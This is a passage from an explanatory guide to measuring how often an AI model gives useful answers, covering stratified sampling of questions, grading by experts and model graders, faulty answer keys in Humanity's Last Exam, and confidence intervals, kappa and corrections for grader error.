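This leaves her with 400 questions, which she divides into groups, or strata, by subject and difficulty. She hides GPT's old replies while rating difficulty, because if "hard" meant "GPT got it wrong", GPT would score low on hard questions by definition. She calls a question routine if she could settle it from the documentation in ten minutes, and hard otherwise.

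| Group | Asked | Drawn | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databases, routine | 150 | 25 | How do I list each customer's latest order in PostgreSQL? |
| Databases, hard | 40 | 20 | Why did this query stop using its index after we upgraded? |
| Networking, routine | 90 | 15 | Which addresses does 10.0.12.0/22 cover? |
| Networking, hard | 30 | 15 | Why do large uploads stall over the VPN when pings get through? |
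| Statistics, routine | 60 | 10 | How do I test whether two conversion rates differ? |
| Statistics, hard | 30 | 15 | How do I calculate a confidence interval when each server supplies many readings? |

She draws questions at random within each group. In a spreadsheet, she can give every question a random number, sort by that number and take as many as she needs from the top. Choosing by hand would favour memorable questions, which tend to be the ones GPT answered very well or very badly.

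A simple random draw from all 400 would include only about 25 hard questions. She takes 50 because she expects most of the errors there and wants a closer look at them. Hard questions are then half of her test but only a quarter of what she asks, so she has to weight the results. If GPT gives useful answers to 45 of the 50 routine questions and 30 of the 50 hard ones, the plain average is 75%. The estimate for her actual use is higher:

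0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 60% = 82.5%

She can also look at each group separately, but 10 or 15 questions will reveal only large differences.

She saves the list with a date before asking GPT anything, which helps her avoid dropping a question as unfair just because GPT answered it badly. When a question turns out to have a real fault, such as a missing attachment, she replaces it with the next one in that group's random order, whether or not GPT answered it well, and notes the change. Sadi and colleagues found faults in their draft question file after a first run. They corrected the file and collected every answer again, which is safer when the faults are widespread.

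She keeps each question as she first typed it, including any error message or table layout she pasted in. If she left out something important, she can also write a complete version and ask both. She can then compare how many useful answers the original and complete versions get, to see how much she would gain by writing fuller questions. The complete versions don't count towards the 100.

She asks each question in a new conversation with the memory feature off, so that GPT doesn't draw on an earlier discussion of the same problem. She also keeps any description of herself that she normally gives GPT. When Sadi and colleagues put 50 medical questions to their five models, the answers averaged 188 words if the asker gave no identity and about 260 to 270 if the asker claimed to be a patient, a physician or a researcher.

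Finally, she records the date, the exact model version, the reasoning effort, the tools available and any standing instructions. These details can matter as much as the questions. Forlini reported that on ARC-AGI-3, a test of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, GPT-6 Astra scored 63% with the test's standard harness (the software that gives a model its tools) and 99.9% with a powerful one. Forlini also noted that GPT-5.6 Sol's result on the newer ExploitBench set changed from 5.5% to 11.5% after the launch. OpenAI told her that the higher figure came from a reasoning level that customers could not buy, and the launch page now gives 5.5% again. For GPT-6 Astra, the launch page gives 39.0% on that set, while the system card gives 31.5%.

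The scores on the launch page are the highest at any reasoning effort, and OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may give slightly different output from the versions it tested. The engineer should therefore run her test in the product and at the setting she normally uses.

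## Grading the answers

The engineer now has 100 replies from GPT and must decide which are useful. She can check the query that lists each customer's latest order by running it, and the addresses in 10.0.12.0/22 by working them out on paper. The reply about the query that stopped using its index is harder to grade, because several explanations may fit and only an experiment on the server can tell them apart. She will need more than one grading method, and each is prone to different mistakes.

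### Five ways to establish the right answer

| Method | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | Writing and checking the key, which can take days for a hard question | The key is wrong, or a right reply comes in an unexpected form |
| Running the code | Building the tests and a place to run them | The tests miss a fault or reject a valid solution |
| Machine-checked proof | Translating the problem into a formal language | The formal statement differs from the question |
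| Expert reader | Minutes to hours of skilled time per reply | The expert overlooks an error, or two experts disagree |
| Model grader | Usually a few cents per reply | The grader favours long replies, a familiar style or its own mistakes |

An answer key is easy to reuse, but plain text matching against it often fails on language models' replies because the same answer can be written as "0.5", "1/2" or "half". Many benchmarks therefore use a model to compare replies with the key. Checking whether two answers are equivalent is much easier than judging whether a reply is right without a key, though people call models that do either task "model graders".

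Running the code shows only whether it works in the cases tested. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu et al., 2025) found that KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, overstated models' performance by about 31% because it tried too few edge cases and memory layouts. Tests can also mark correct work as wrong. OSWorld, which measures how well models operate a computer, understated performance by 28% in tasks that used the Chrome browser, because changes to websites had broken some of its automatic checks.

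A careful test also checks for damage. *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, from the model-comparison firm Artificial Analysis, describes AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 simulated office tasks. After the model finishes a task, a program inspects the apps to see which goals the model achieved and whether it broke anything that was in order before. If it did, the task scores zero. Even thorough tests don't show whether a project's maintainers would accept a model's code.

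A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof and rejects any faulty one. However, the problem can still be mistranslated into formal language. In Lean, subtracting 5 from 3 as natural numbers gives 0, because that type has no negative values. Somebody who forgets this may write a different theorem from the one they meant, and Lean will accept a valid proof of it. An expert still has to read the formal statement, though that is usually much quicker than checking the proof. Proofs that nobody has formalized need human referees, which First Proof uses.

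### Wrong answer keys in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. The Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI led its creation. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how the questions were chosen. Writers first tried each question on several leading models, and it went forward only if the models failed. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which expert reviewers and the organizers then reduced to the final set.

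This filter keeps most of the questions whose answer key is wrong, because a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong. Suppose each attempt was a separate question and 5% of the keys were wrong. The filter would pass nearly all of those 3,500 faulty questions but only about 9,500 of the 66,500 sound ones. The share of wrong keys would have risen from 5% to 27% before any expert saw a question. The reviewers could have removed the faulty questions, but their instructions did not require them to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes.

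In 2025 FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, audited the text-only chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported the result. The headline slightly overstates the finding, because the audit counted answers that published research directly contradicts. One question asked how long a single-dose ampoule remains usable after opening in a sterile environment, and the answer key gave one hour. According to FutureHouse and an outside expert, the one-hour limit in the pharmacy standard applies to vials, and staff should use an opened ampoule immediately.

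FutureHouse reported a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 3.7 percentage points for its 29% figure, which looks too narrow. By the usual formula, an interval that narrow requires a random sample of about 580 questions, but HLE has only about 450 in biology, medicine and chemistry, including those with images. FutureHouse may have reported the standard error by mistake, since a sample of 150 would have a standard error of 3.7 points. The true margin would then be about 7 points, and the audit would still have found a serious problem. The reported interval could still be right if FutureHouse checked more than half of the questions and corrected for the small pool.

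The revised preprint of *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) responds to FutureHouse with another expert review of biology, chemistry and health questions, commissioned by the HLE team. The review found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert had been enough to flag a question. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer key counts as wrong, since either a lone dissenter or the person who wrote the key may be mistaken. Even 18% is too high for a test that treats every key as correct.

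Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, then checked all the subjects. In *HLE-Verified*, they accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. The repairs covered unclear wording, missing conditions and faulty notation as well as wrong answers, and many of the uncertain questions may be sound, so these figures do not mean that nearly three quarters of the answer keys were false.

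The eight models that Zhai and colleagues tested scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the repairs. On questions where the original wording or answer had been wrong, they gained 30 to 40 points. If they gained nothing on the other questions, roughly a quarter of the tested questions were faulty, which is close to the estimates for chemistry and biology. A company that sells models has some interest in higher scores, but this comparison also included other companies' models.

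Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. GPT-5 scored 25.3% on HLE, so it probably lost most of its points on questions it couldn't answer. If a fifth of the answers in the key are wrong, a model that scores 75% may have lost most of the other 25 points because of those errors.

The makers have since issued HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, half testing reasoning and half testing knowledge. Artificial Analysis now uses it in its overall index of model ability. A model still grades each reply by comparing it with the answer key, so any errors left in the key will cause correct replies to be marked wrong.

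The engineer can look for mistakes in her own key as Zhai and colleagues did, by comparing it with several models' independent attempts. When two models from different companies agree on an answer that differs from her key, she should recheck her answer. She should also recheck some questions where the models matched the key, because if she looks only at the mismatches, her corrections can only raise the scores.

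### What expert readers miss

Many questions have no answer key, so someone who knows the subject has to read the replies. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, studied what such readers notice. Two scientists asked a question-answering system 68 questions about papers they had written and commented on its answers. The team then sorted their comments into 20 error patterns in seven categories.

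| Category | Example from the study |
|---|---|
| Incorrect answer | Gave differences of 2% and 16% where the paper reported 1–14% |
| Hallucination | Expanded "BVI noise" as "Boundary Value Problem" instead of "Blade Vortex Interaction" |
| Incomplete answer | Named four microphone measurements but left out the test conditions |
| Question interpretation | Described the properties of diffractive optics when asked how people make them |
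| Synthesis | Discussed each paper separately when asked how the research had developed |
| Formatting | Used different symbols in an equation from those in the paper |
| System failure | Reported that the paper had no numerical results, although a table contained them |

Ten other scientists at NASA's Langley Research Center then each wrote twelve questions about three of their own papers. They judged the answers aloud, first in their own way and then with a 34-question checklist based on the categories. Unprompted, all ten noticed places where the system had misunderstood a paper, and eight noticed wrong details.

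Only one of the ten experts deliberately checked the citations. Others found citation errors by chance, including a scientist who noticed mistakes in their own name. With the checklist, more experts found invented or incorrect citation details: eight according to the study's table, five according to its text. These experts were grading answers about their own papers, and few engineers know their subject that well.

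The experts always used the checklist second, so some of the new errors they found may come from reading a second time. Most probably don't, because the experts found few further errors in categories they had already covered, such as misunderstandings of a paper. The system used Mixtral 8x7B, a small and old model, so its errors are a poor guide to what GPT gets wrong now. The finding about citations is about readers' habits, which a better model doesn't improve. People may even check less when errors are rarer.

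The errors found also depend on the grader's expertise. Before sorting, the team had 49 labels for errors, of which 15 came only from the scientists and 14 only from the language-model developer. The developer thought one answer about tests of a microphone array lacked detail, while the scientist saw that it had skipped the main first test, where most of the lessons were learned. Some experts wanted full technical detail, while others called the same detail wordy.

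### A procedure for two graders

Writing the criteria down settles such differences before anyone sees a reply. For the question about uploads that stall over the VPN, the engineer might require a reply to identify packet size as a likely cause and give a test that confirms it. She also lists what makes a reply harmful, such as advice to turn off the firewall and leave it off. For every question, the graders must open each cited source to check that it exists and supports the claim. The Langley experts found their long checklist tiring, so she keeps only items that could change a grade.

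She then hides the source of each reply by removing model names, putting all the replies in the same font and layout, and shuffling them. If she is comparing two models, each grader sees replies from both. Hiding the names removes the simplest reason for favouring one model, though a grader who has used ChatGPT a lot may still recognize its style.

Two people who know the subject grade every reply without consulting each other. At ten minutes a reply, 100 replies take them about 33 hours in total. If that is too much, the second grader can grade a random 40 of the replies. That is enough to reveal badly written criteria but gives only a rough measure of agreement.

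The table shows how two graders, Ana and Ben, might grade the 100 replies.

| | Ben: useful | Ben: not useful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana: useful | 60 | 12 | 72 |
| Ana: not useful | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 68 | 32 | 100 |

They agree on 80 replies, but some of that agreement would have happened by luck. Two people who each approved about 70% of replies at random would often approve the same ones. Cohen's kappa, written κ, corrects for this:

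κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. By chance, both would approve a reply in 0.72 × 0.68 = 49.0% of cases and both would reject it in 0.28 × 0.32 = 9.0%, so pₑ is 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. By a common convention, 0.52 is moderate agreement and anything above 0.6 is substantial.

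Kappa can mislead when nearly all the replies are good. Suppose that, out of 100 replies, Ana and Ben both approve 90, and each rejects five that the other approves. They agree 90% of the time, yet kappa is slightly below zero, because two people who each approved 95% of replies at random would agree on 90.5%. The low value is still informative, because Ana and Ben never agreed that a reply was bad. An evaluator should publish the whole table along with kappa. For the five-grade scale, weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between neighbouring grades less than one between "usable" and "harmful".

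Two graders can also make the same mistake, as Sadi and colleagues' raters at first did with requests for clarification. A high kappa would not reveal it.

The graders also need a rule for disputes. Zhai and colleagues had two expert teams propose repairs independently, then had other experts choose or combine them, and set aside the questions that nobody could settle. The same approach works for replies:

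1. Calculate kappa from the original grades, before any discussion.
2. Have each grader write down a reason for each disputed grade. If one of them simply missed something, such as a line in the documentation, they correct the grade.
3. If the criterion was unclear, rewrite it and regrade every reply it affects, including those on which the graders agreed.
4. Give the remaining disputes to a third expert, who sees both reasons but not who gave them.
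5. If the third expert can't decide, record the reply as unresolved.

If 66 of 100 replies are useful and four remain unresolved, the useful share is between 66% and 70%. Dropping the four would give 68.75%, which looks more exact than it is.

### How model graders go wrong

A model can grade thousands of replies overnight, but it tends to make the same kind of mistake every time, so grading more replies doesn't average the mistakes out.

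Model graders tend to score long replies higher, and a grader may also score replies higher when they are written in its own style. Removing the author's name doesn't solve this, because the wording and layout remain. In AA-Briefcase, a test of long office projects, Artificial Analysis uses panels of three graders, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to reduce favouritism towards a grader's own model family. A single grader decides each comparison or criterion, without a panel vote, and the work is split evenly among the three. If one grader favours its own family, that family benefits in about a third of the decisions instead of all of them.

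Mistakes are harder to detect when the grader shares them. Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 questions correctly, and a grader without an answer key accepts all the right answers. The first model has the same misconceptions as the grader, so the grader accepts 12 of its 20 wrong answers. The second model makes different mistakes, and the grader accepts only four of them. The first model therefore scores 92% and the second 84%, although they are equally accurate. A panel of graders helps little if all its members learned the same error from the same web pages. Giving the grader a correct answer key helps because it no longer relies on its own knowledge.

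Graders can't detect some errors because they aren't given the material needed to find them. The AA-Briefcase graders see the finished work but not the files it cites, so their instructions tell them to check that citations are present, specific and well formed, and not to fail a reply because they can't open a source. This is fair to the model being tested, but an invented citation in the right format would pass. The Langley experts had access to the papers, but most of the time they didn't check them either.

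The engineer can test a model grader before relying on it. She takes 20 replies that she has already graded and adds two paragraphs of true but irrelevant text to each. If the grades rise, the grader is rewarding length. She can also have a different model reword the replies without changing their content, to test whether style affects the grades. She can plant one serious error in each good reply, such as a wrong unit or a command that deletes data, and count how many the grader catches.

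### Length on HealthBench

A grader can apply its criteria perfectly and still favour long replies. In HealthBench's 5,000 medical conversations, a reply that covers six possible causes will usually meet more criteria than one that covers the two most likely, even if a doctor would prefer the shorter one. OpenAI acknowledges in the GPT-6 Astra card that long answers can artificially raise such scores.

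OpenAI's length adjustment also covers HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks from clinicians' work. There OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, about half the rate on the main test, and again rewards shorter replies. GPT-6 Astra's replies on the Professional set averaged 3,185 characters and scored 68.2 before the adjustment:

68.2 − (3,185 − 2,000)/500 × 1.47 = 64.7

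| Model | Professional: length | Before | After | Main test: length | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 3,185 | 68.2 | 64.7 | 1,760 | 56.9 | 58.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,228 | 64.1 | 60.5 | 1,764 | 55.6 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3,618 | 62.4 | 57.7 | 2,285 | 58.7 | 57.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 3,389 | 59.8 | 55.7 | 1,930 | 55.4 | 55.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,818 | 57.2 | 51.8 | 2,313 | 58.4 | 56.5 |

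Adjusting for length leaves the order of the five models unchanged on the Professional set and widens Astra's lead over GPT-5.5 from 11.0 points to 12.9. On the main test, Terra and GPT-5.5 both score higher than Astra before the adjustment, but Astra is first after it. The main test is therefore the only one of the two where Astra's lead depends on how heavily one counts length.

The deduction per character is the same for all text, whether it is a warning about a dangerous drug interaction or a repeated summary, so a longer reply scores higher only if the extra text meets enough criteria to offset the deduction. An evaluator with a smaller test can address padding directly by adding a criterion such as "contains nothing the asker would skip", although graders will disagree about that more often than about facts.

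OpenAI believes the leading models are approaching a "noise ceiling" on the main test, beyond which remaining differences would reflect inconsistent criteria and grading more than the quality of the replies. Artificial Analysis grades HealthBench with GPT-4.1 and its Professional set with GPT-5.4. Both graders are OpenAI models, so they could give higher scores to replies written in a style like their own, which would favor OpenAI's models over those of other companies.

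### How closely model graders match experts

The evidence on how well model graders match people is mixed. OpenAI's claim grader agreed with people 75% of the time, but it could search the web and only had to check short factual statements. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite SciEx, in which university instructors marked free-form exam answers. A model's marks came close to theirs, but not close enough to do without expert oversight. Judging whether a reply missed the main point of a question is probably harder for a model, because it requires understanding why the person asked.

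Updates to a grader can also change a model's score when the model itself hasn't changed. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in August that scores on its index had risen slightly after it made its grading more robust, though the rankings stayed largely the same. In one test, a simulation of banking tasks, some runs had been misgraded when a model hit a problem and then recovered. Comparisons over time are therefore reliable only if the same version of the grader marked both sets of replies.

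A figure such as "75% agreement with experts" means little unless the reader knows how often experts agree with each other. If Ana and Ben agree on 80% of replies, nobody should expect a model to agree with either of them 95% of the time. The engineer can have the model grade the same 100 replies and calculate its kappa with each of them. If both values are close to 0.52, Ana and Ben's kappa with each other, the model agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other.

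She should then compare the model's grades with the settled grades and count its mistakes in each direction. If 70 of the 100 replies are useful, and the model wrongly rejects seven of them and wrongly accepts seven of the 30 bad ones, its total is still correct. On a harder set with 30 useful replies and 70 bad ones, the same error rates would make it reject three useful replies and accept about 16 bad ones, so the measured useful share would be 43% instead of 30%. She can use both error rates to correct the share.

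## Calculating the useful share and its margin of error

Suppose two people grade the engineer's 100 replies, agree on 90 and, after settling the rest, count 78 as useful. With a different random draw of questions, the count might have been 74 or 83. A confidence interval is a range around the 78% that allows for this chance variation, and the margin of error is half its width. If she repeated the test many times with fresh draws, about 95% of her 95% confidence intervals would contain the true share. The interval does not account for unsuitable questions or careless grading.

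### The Wilson interval

The textbook interval for a share p measured on n questions is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n). It works badly when n is small or p is near 0 or 100%. If all 100 replies were useful, it would give a margin of zero, even though the next reply might not be useful.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the textbook method for testing language models, and it suits benchmarks with thousands of questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tried it on simulated tests where they knew the true accuracy. With 100 questions, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. For small tests they recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, which is easy to calculate by hand:

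[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 78 useful replies out of 100:

(0.7992 ± 0.0834) / 1.0384 = 0.69 to 0.85

So the true share is probably between 69% and 85%, if for now we treat the 100 questions as a simple random draw. The textbook formula gives nearly the same range, 70% to 86%. The choice of formula matters more for the engineer's smaller groups. If 8 of her 10 routine statistics questions get useful answers, the Wilson interval is 49% to 94%, while the textbook interval is 55% to an impossible 105%.

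### How many questions to ask

To plan a test, an evaluator can turn the textbook formula around. For a margin m and an expected share p, the number of questions needed is

n = 1.96² × p(1−p) / m²

The table uses an expected share of 80%. The last column assumes two graders who each spend ten minutes on a reply.

| Margin of error | Questions needed | Total grading time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 60 | 20 hours |
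| 5 points | about 250 | 80 hours |
| 3 points | about 680 | 230 hours |
| 1 point | about 6,100 | 2,000 hours |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as many questions. A margin of 5 percentage points is precise enough for most people deciding whether to use GPT for a task.

Measuring rare errors takes a larger sample. If none of 60 answers contains a harmful error, the true rate could still be close to 5%, because a model with that rate would answer 60 questions without one about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ = 0.046). By the rule of three, after n answers without an error, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 answers without an error, and ruling out a rate above one in a thousand takes about 3,000. A private test of 100 questions can't show that GPT is safe for work where one bad answer in a thousand would be a disaster.

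### Correcting for a model grader's mistakes

These grading times explain why evaluators turn to model graders. Suppose that a model, instead of the two people, had passed 78 of the 100 replies. Its sensitivity is the share of useful replies it passes, and its specificity is the share of useless ones it rejects. If these are 95% and 70%, it passes 95% of the useful replies and, by mistake, 30% of the useless ones. Working backwards from the observed share gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test:

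true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.65 = 74%

The counts agree: the grader would pass about 70 of the 74 useful replies and 8 of the 26 useless ones, which makes 78.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply this correction to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With the rates above, the raw share is right only when the true share is 86%. It is too high when the true share is lower than that, and too low when the true share is higher.

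To estimate the two rates, the engineer hand-grades some replies without seeing the model's verdicts. Say she uses 60 replies from an earlier round and finds 40 useful, of which the model passed 38, and 20 useless, of which it rejected 14. Those counts give 95% and 70%, but 14 out of 20 is a rough estimate, and its uncertainty carries over into the result. Lee and colleagues give the variance as

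[p(1−p)/n + (1−θ)² × q₀(1−q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1−q₁)/m₁] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)²

where p is the observed share, θ the corrected one, q₁ the sensitivity and q₀ the specificity. The model graded n replies, and the engineer hand-graded m₁ useful and m₀ useless ones. The margin of error is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. If she knew both rates exactly, dividing by 0.65 would still widen her margin from 8 points to 12.5. The uncertainty in the rates brings it to 17, so the corrected interval runs from 57% to 91%. An adjustment for small samples lowers the bottom end to 55%.

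She would have had a smaller margin without the model. Hand-grading 60 randomly chosen replies would have given a margin of 11 points, whereas the corrected margin would fall only to about 11 even if the model graded an unlimited number of replies. Lee and colleagues found the same problem with all seven graders they examined on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. Using the human labels directly on the test gave a more precise result than using them to correct the grader. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, GPT-4.1-mini graded accurately enough for the corrected result to be more precise.

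### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, makes better use of the hand grades. Suppose a company has 1,000 replies, hand-grades a random 100 and finds 78 useful. The model grader passes 81 of the same 100 replies and 77% of the other 900. Its pass rate was three points too high on the hand-graded replies, so the basic version of the method subtracts three points from 77% and gets 74%.

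A refinement called PPI++ starts from the hand-graded share and adjusts it by only part of the difference between the two sets of model grades:

estimate = 78% + λ × (77% − 81%)

The weight λ depends on how closely the model's grades follow the human ones. If the model passed 74 of the 78 useful replies and 7 of the 22 useless ones, the best λ is about 0.63 and the estimate is 75.5%. The margin of error falls from 8.1 points with the hand grades alone to 6.3 points, the same as the company would get by hand-grading about 166 replies. If the model's grades were uninformative, λ would be near zero and they would have little effect on the estimate or its margin.

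*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two corrections on votes from Chatbot Arena, with human labels for a tenth of the data. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide with the Rogan–Gladen formula. The graders were weak. When GPT-5.2 predicted whether people would prefer Claude Opus 4 or Qwen3-235B, its sensitivity was 64% and its specificity 50%. Votes are largely a matter of taste, so a grader should do better at judging whether a command works.

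PPI++ is stricter, though, because it requires the hand-graded replies to resemble the rest, including in the share that are useful. If the company hand-grades the replies that look suspicious, the estimate will be biased. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that most of these methods assume evaluators choose what to label without looking at earlier results. The Rogan–Gladen formula tolerates a different mix of good and bad replies, provided that the grader's sensitivity and specificity stay the same.

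The grader's error rates may change with the model under test. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but with Mistral Large as the grader, the raw grades put it 12.7 points behind. The Rogan–Gladen formula, using one pair of error rates for both models, put it 33 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. The grader could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and the correction magnified the error. PPI++ with separate hand grades for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead as 14.9 points. An evaluator comparing two models should therefore hand-grade replies from both.

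*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) gives rules of thumb for deciding whether a grader is worth using. The square of the correlation between its grades and people's should be at least 0.4, and below 0.2 the grader is too poor to use. The company's grader reaches about 0.44. Arawjo's software also does not report results from fewer than 15 human labels. Raw grades can mislead even when they agree closely with people's. In Arawjo's simulations, for many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk of finding a difference that isn't real was highest when agreement was "almost perfect".

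The choice of grader and the wording of its instructions also add uncertainty. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) found that ordinary standard errors, which ignore these choices, were 53–70% smaller than corrected ones in its safety and ideology tests. Grading more replies makes this worse, because the confidence interval narrows around a value that may be wrong.

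### Why repeats are not new questions

GPT's answers vary from run to run, so an evaluator may ask each question several times. Asking 50 questions five times produces 250 answers, but if GPT doesn't know how a certain VPN handles large packets, it will probably fail that question all five times. The correlation within a question, r, measures how alike the grades for the same question are. It is 0 if they are no more alike than grades for different questions, and 1 if all repeats get the same grade. With k repeats of each question,

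effective number of answers = total answers / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

If answers to the same question have a correlation of r = 0.6, asking 50 questions five times each gives the equivalent of 250 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 74, independent answers. At a useful share of 78%, the margin of error is about 9.5 percentage points, compared with 11.5 for asking the 50 questions once and 5 for asking 250 different questions. More repeats would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would be equivalent to only 50 / 0.6, or about 83, independent answers.

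*CyclicJudge* (2026) found that stronger models give more consistent output, which makes repeating a question less informative. When questions are repeated, the simplest correct method is to average the grades for each question and calculate the margin of error from the 50 averages.

Related questions cause the same problem. If ten of the engineer's questions came from one network failure, GPT may get all of them wrong for the same reason. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test where many questions share a passage. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which is about half the 95% margin. On MGSM, which asks the same mathematics questions in several languages, it nearly doubled. The engineer avoids much of this by keeping only the first message about each problem.

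### Weighting by what she asks

The 78% understates how well GPT does in the engineer's ordinary use, because her test includes a larger share of hard questions than she normally asks. Suppose the 78 useful replies are divided like this:

| Kind of question | Share of what she asks | Useful replies in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | 75% | 46 of 50 (92%) |
| Hard | 25% | 32 of 50 (64%) |

Her weighted share is 0.75 × 92% + 0.25 × 64% = 85%. She needs only two weights because, within each level of difficulty, she drew questions from the three subjects in proportion to how often she asks about them.

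The standard error combines those of the two groups, each multiplied by its weight:

√(0.75² × 0.92 × 0.08/50 + 0.25² × 0.64 × 0.36/50) = 0.033

A simple random sample with a useful share of 85% would need about 114 questions to be this precise. The Wilson formula then gives an interval of 77% to 90%.

This interval applies to questions like hers, including future ones. If she only wanted to know about the 400 in her history, it would be slightly narrower, because she has already tested a quarter of them. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for benchmarks in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for NIST, the US standards agency. They separate accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is the measure people need when choosing a model for their own work. NIST's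 *New Report* explains that two models can differ significantly on the first measure but not on the second.

### Comparing two models

The engineer also gives the 100 questions to a competing model, and the same graders count 68 of its replies as useful. If she treats the results as two separate samples, GPT's 10-point lead has a margin of error of about 12 points, so it could be luck. But both models answered the same questions, so she can compare them question by question.

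| | Competitor: useful | Competitor: not useful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT: useful | 65 | 13 |
| GPT: not useful | 3 | 19 |

On 84 questions the models did equally well or badly, so only the other 16 help to separate them. If b is the number that only GPT got right and c the number that only the competitor did, the standard error of the difference is

√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(16 − 100/100) / 100 = 0.039

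The margin is now 7.6 points, and the interval for GPT's lead runs from about 2 to 18 points. This interval comes from a textbook formula and may be too narrow with 100 questions. As a check, she can treat the 16 questions as coin tosses. If the models were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would occur only about 2% of the time. GPT is probably better on her test, though perhaps by very little. To compare the models on her ordinary use, she should weight the differences as she weighted the shares.

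A test of this size cannot reliably detect small differences between the models. If they disagree on about 16% of questions, the true gap must be about 11 points for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting it. In Miller's worked example, detecting a 3-point gap with the same probability takes about 1,000 questions.

Comparing many models also increases the risk of false positives. Ten models form 45 pairs, and if all ten were equally good, about two pairs would still differ "significantly" at the usual 5% level. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, tested six models on 1,497 shared questions and concluded that anyone claiming a ranking needs to pair results question by question and correct for the number of comparisons. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles pairing, repeats and multiple comparisons.

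### Reporting the result

Arawjo cites a survey of more than 400 published benchmark papers in which only 16% reported any statistics at all. The engineer can give her colleagues everything they need in one long sentence:

> Model X (November 2026 version, medium reasoning effort, web search on) gave useful answers to an estimated 85% of my database, networking and statistics questions (95% confidence interval 77% to 90%). An answer is useful if it can be used as it stands or after a small repair. I drew 100 questions at random within groups from the 400 I asked over three months, and put each to the model once. Of the 100 replies, 78 were useful, and I weighted the results by how often I ask each kind of question to get the 85% estimate. Two people graded every reply without seeing the model's name. They agreed on 90 of the 100 before discussion.

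## Measured accuracy on factual questions in technical fields

The engineer's 85% applies to her questions about databases, networking and statistics, so it is of little use to a lawyer or a chemist. AA-Omniscience, the benchmark that includes the coke question, covers 42 topics in six fields: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and a combined field of science, engineering and mathematics. It tests how well models answer factual questions without looking anything up.

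### How AA-Omniscience works

Jackson and colleagues built the original 6,000 questions with an automated agent running on GPT-5. The agent took facts from authoritative sources, such as a software maker's own documentation, and turned each into a question with one short answer. It then revised or deleted the faulty questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has many right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case from 2020. It deleted a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation last changed because the question didn't test knowledge of Python.

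Jackson and colleagues wanted questions that only an expert in the field could answer. They tested candidate questions on models from several companies and used the results to keep the set difficult. They acknowledge that the wording may slightly favor GPT-5 and related models, because GPT-5 wrote it.

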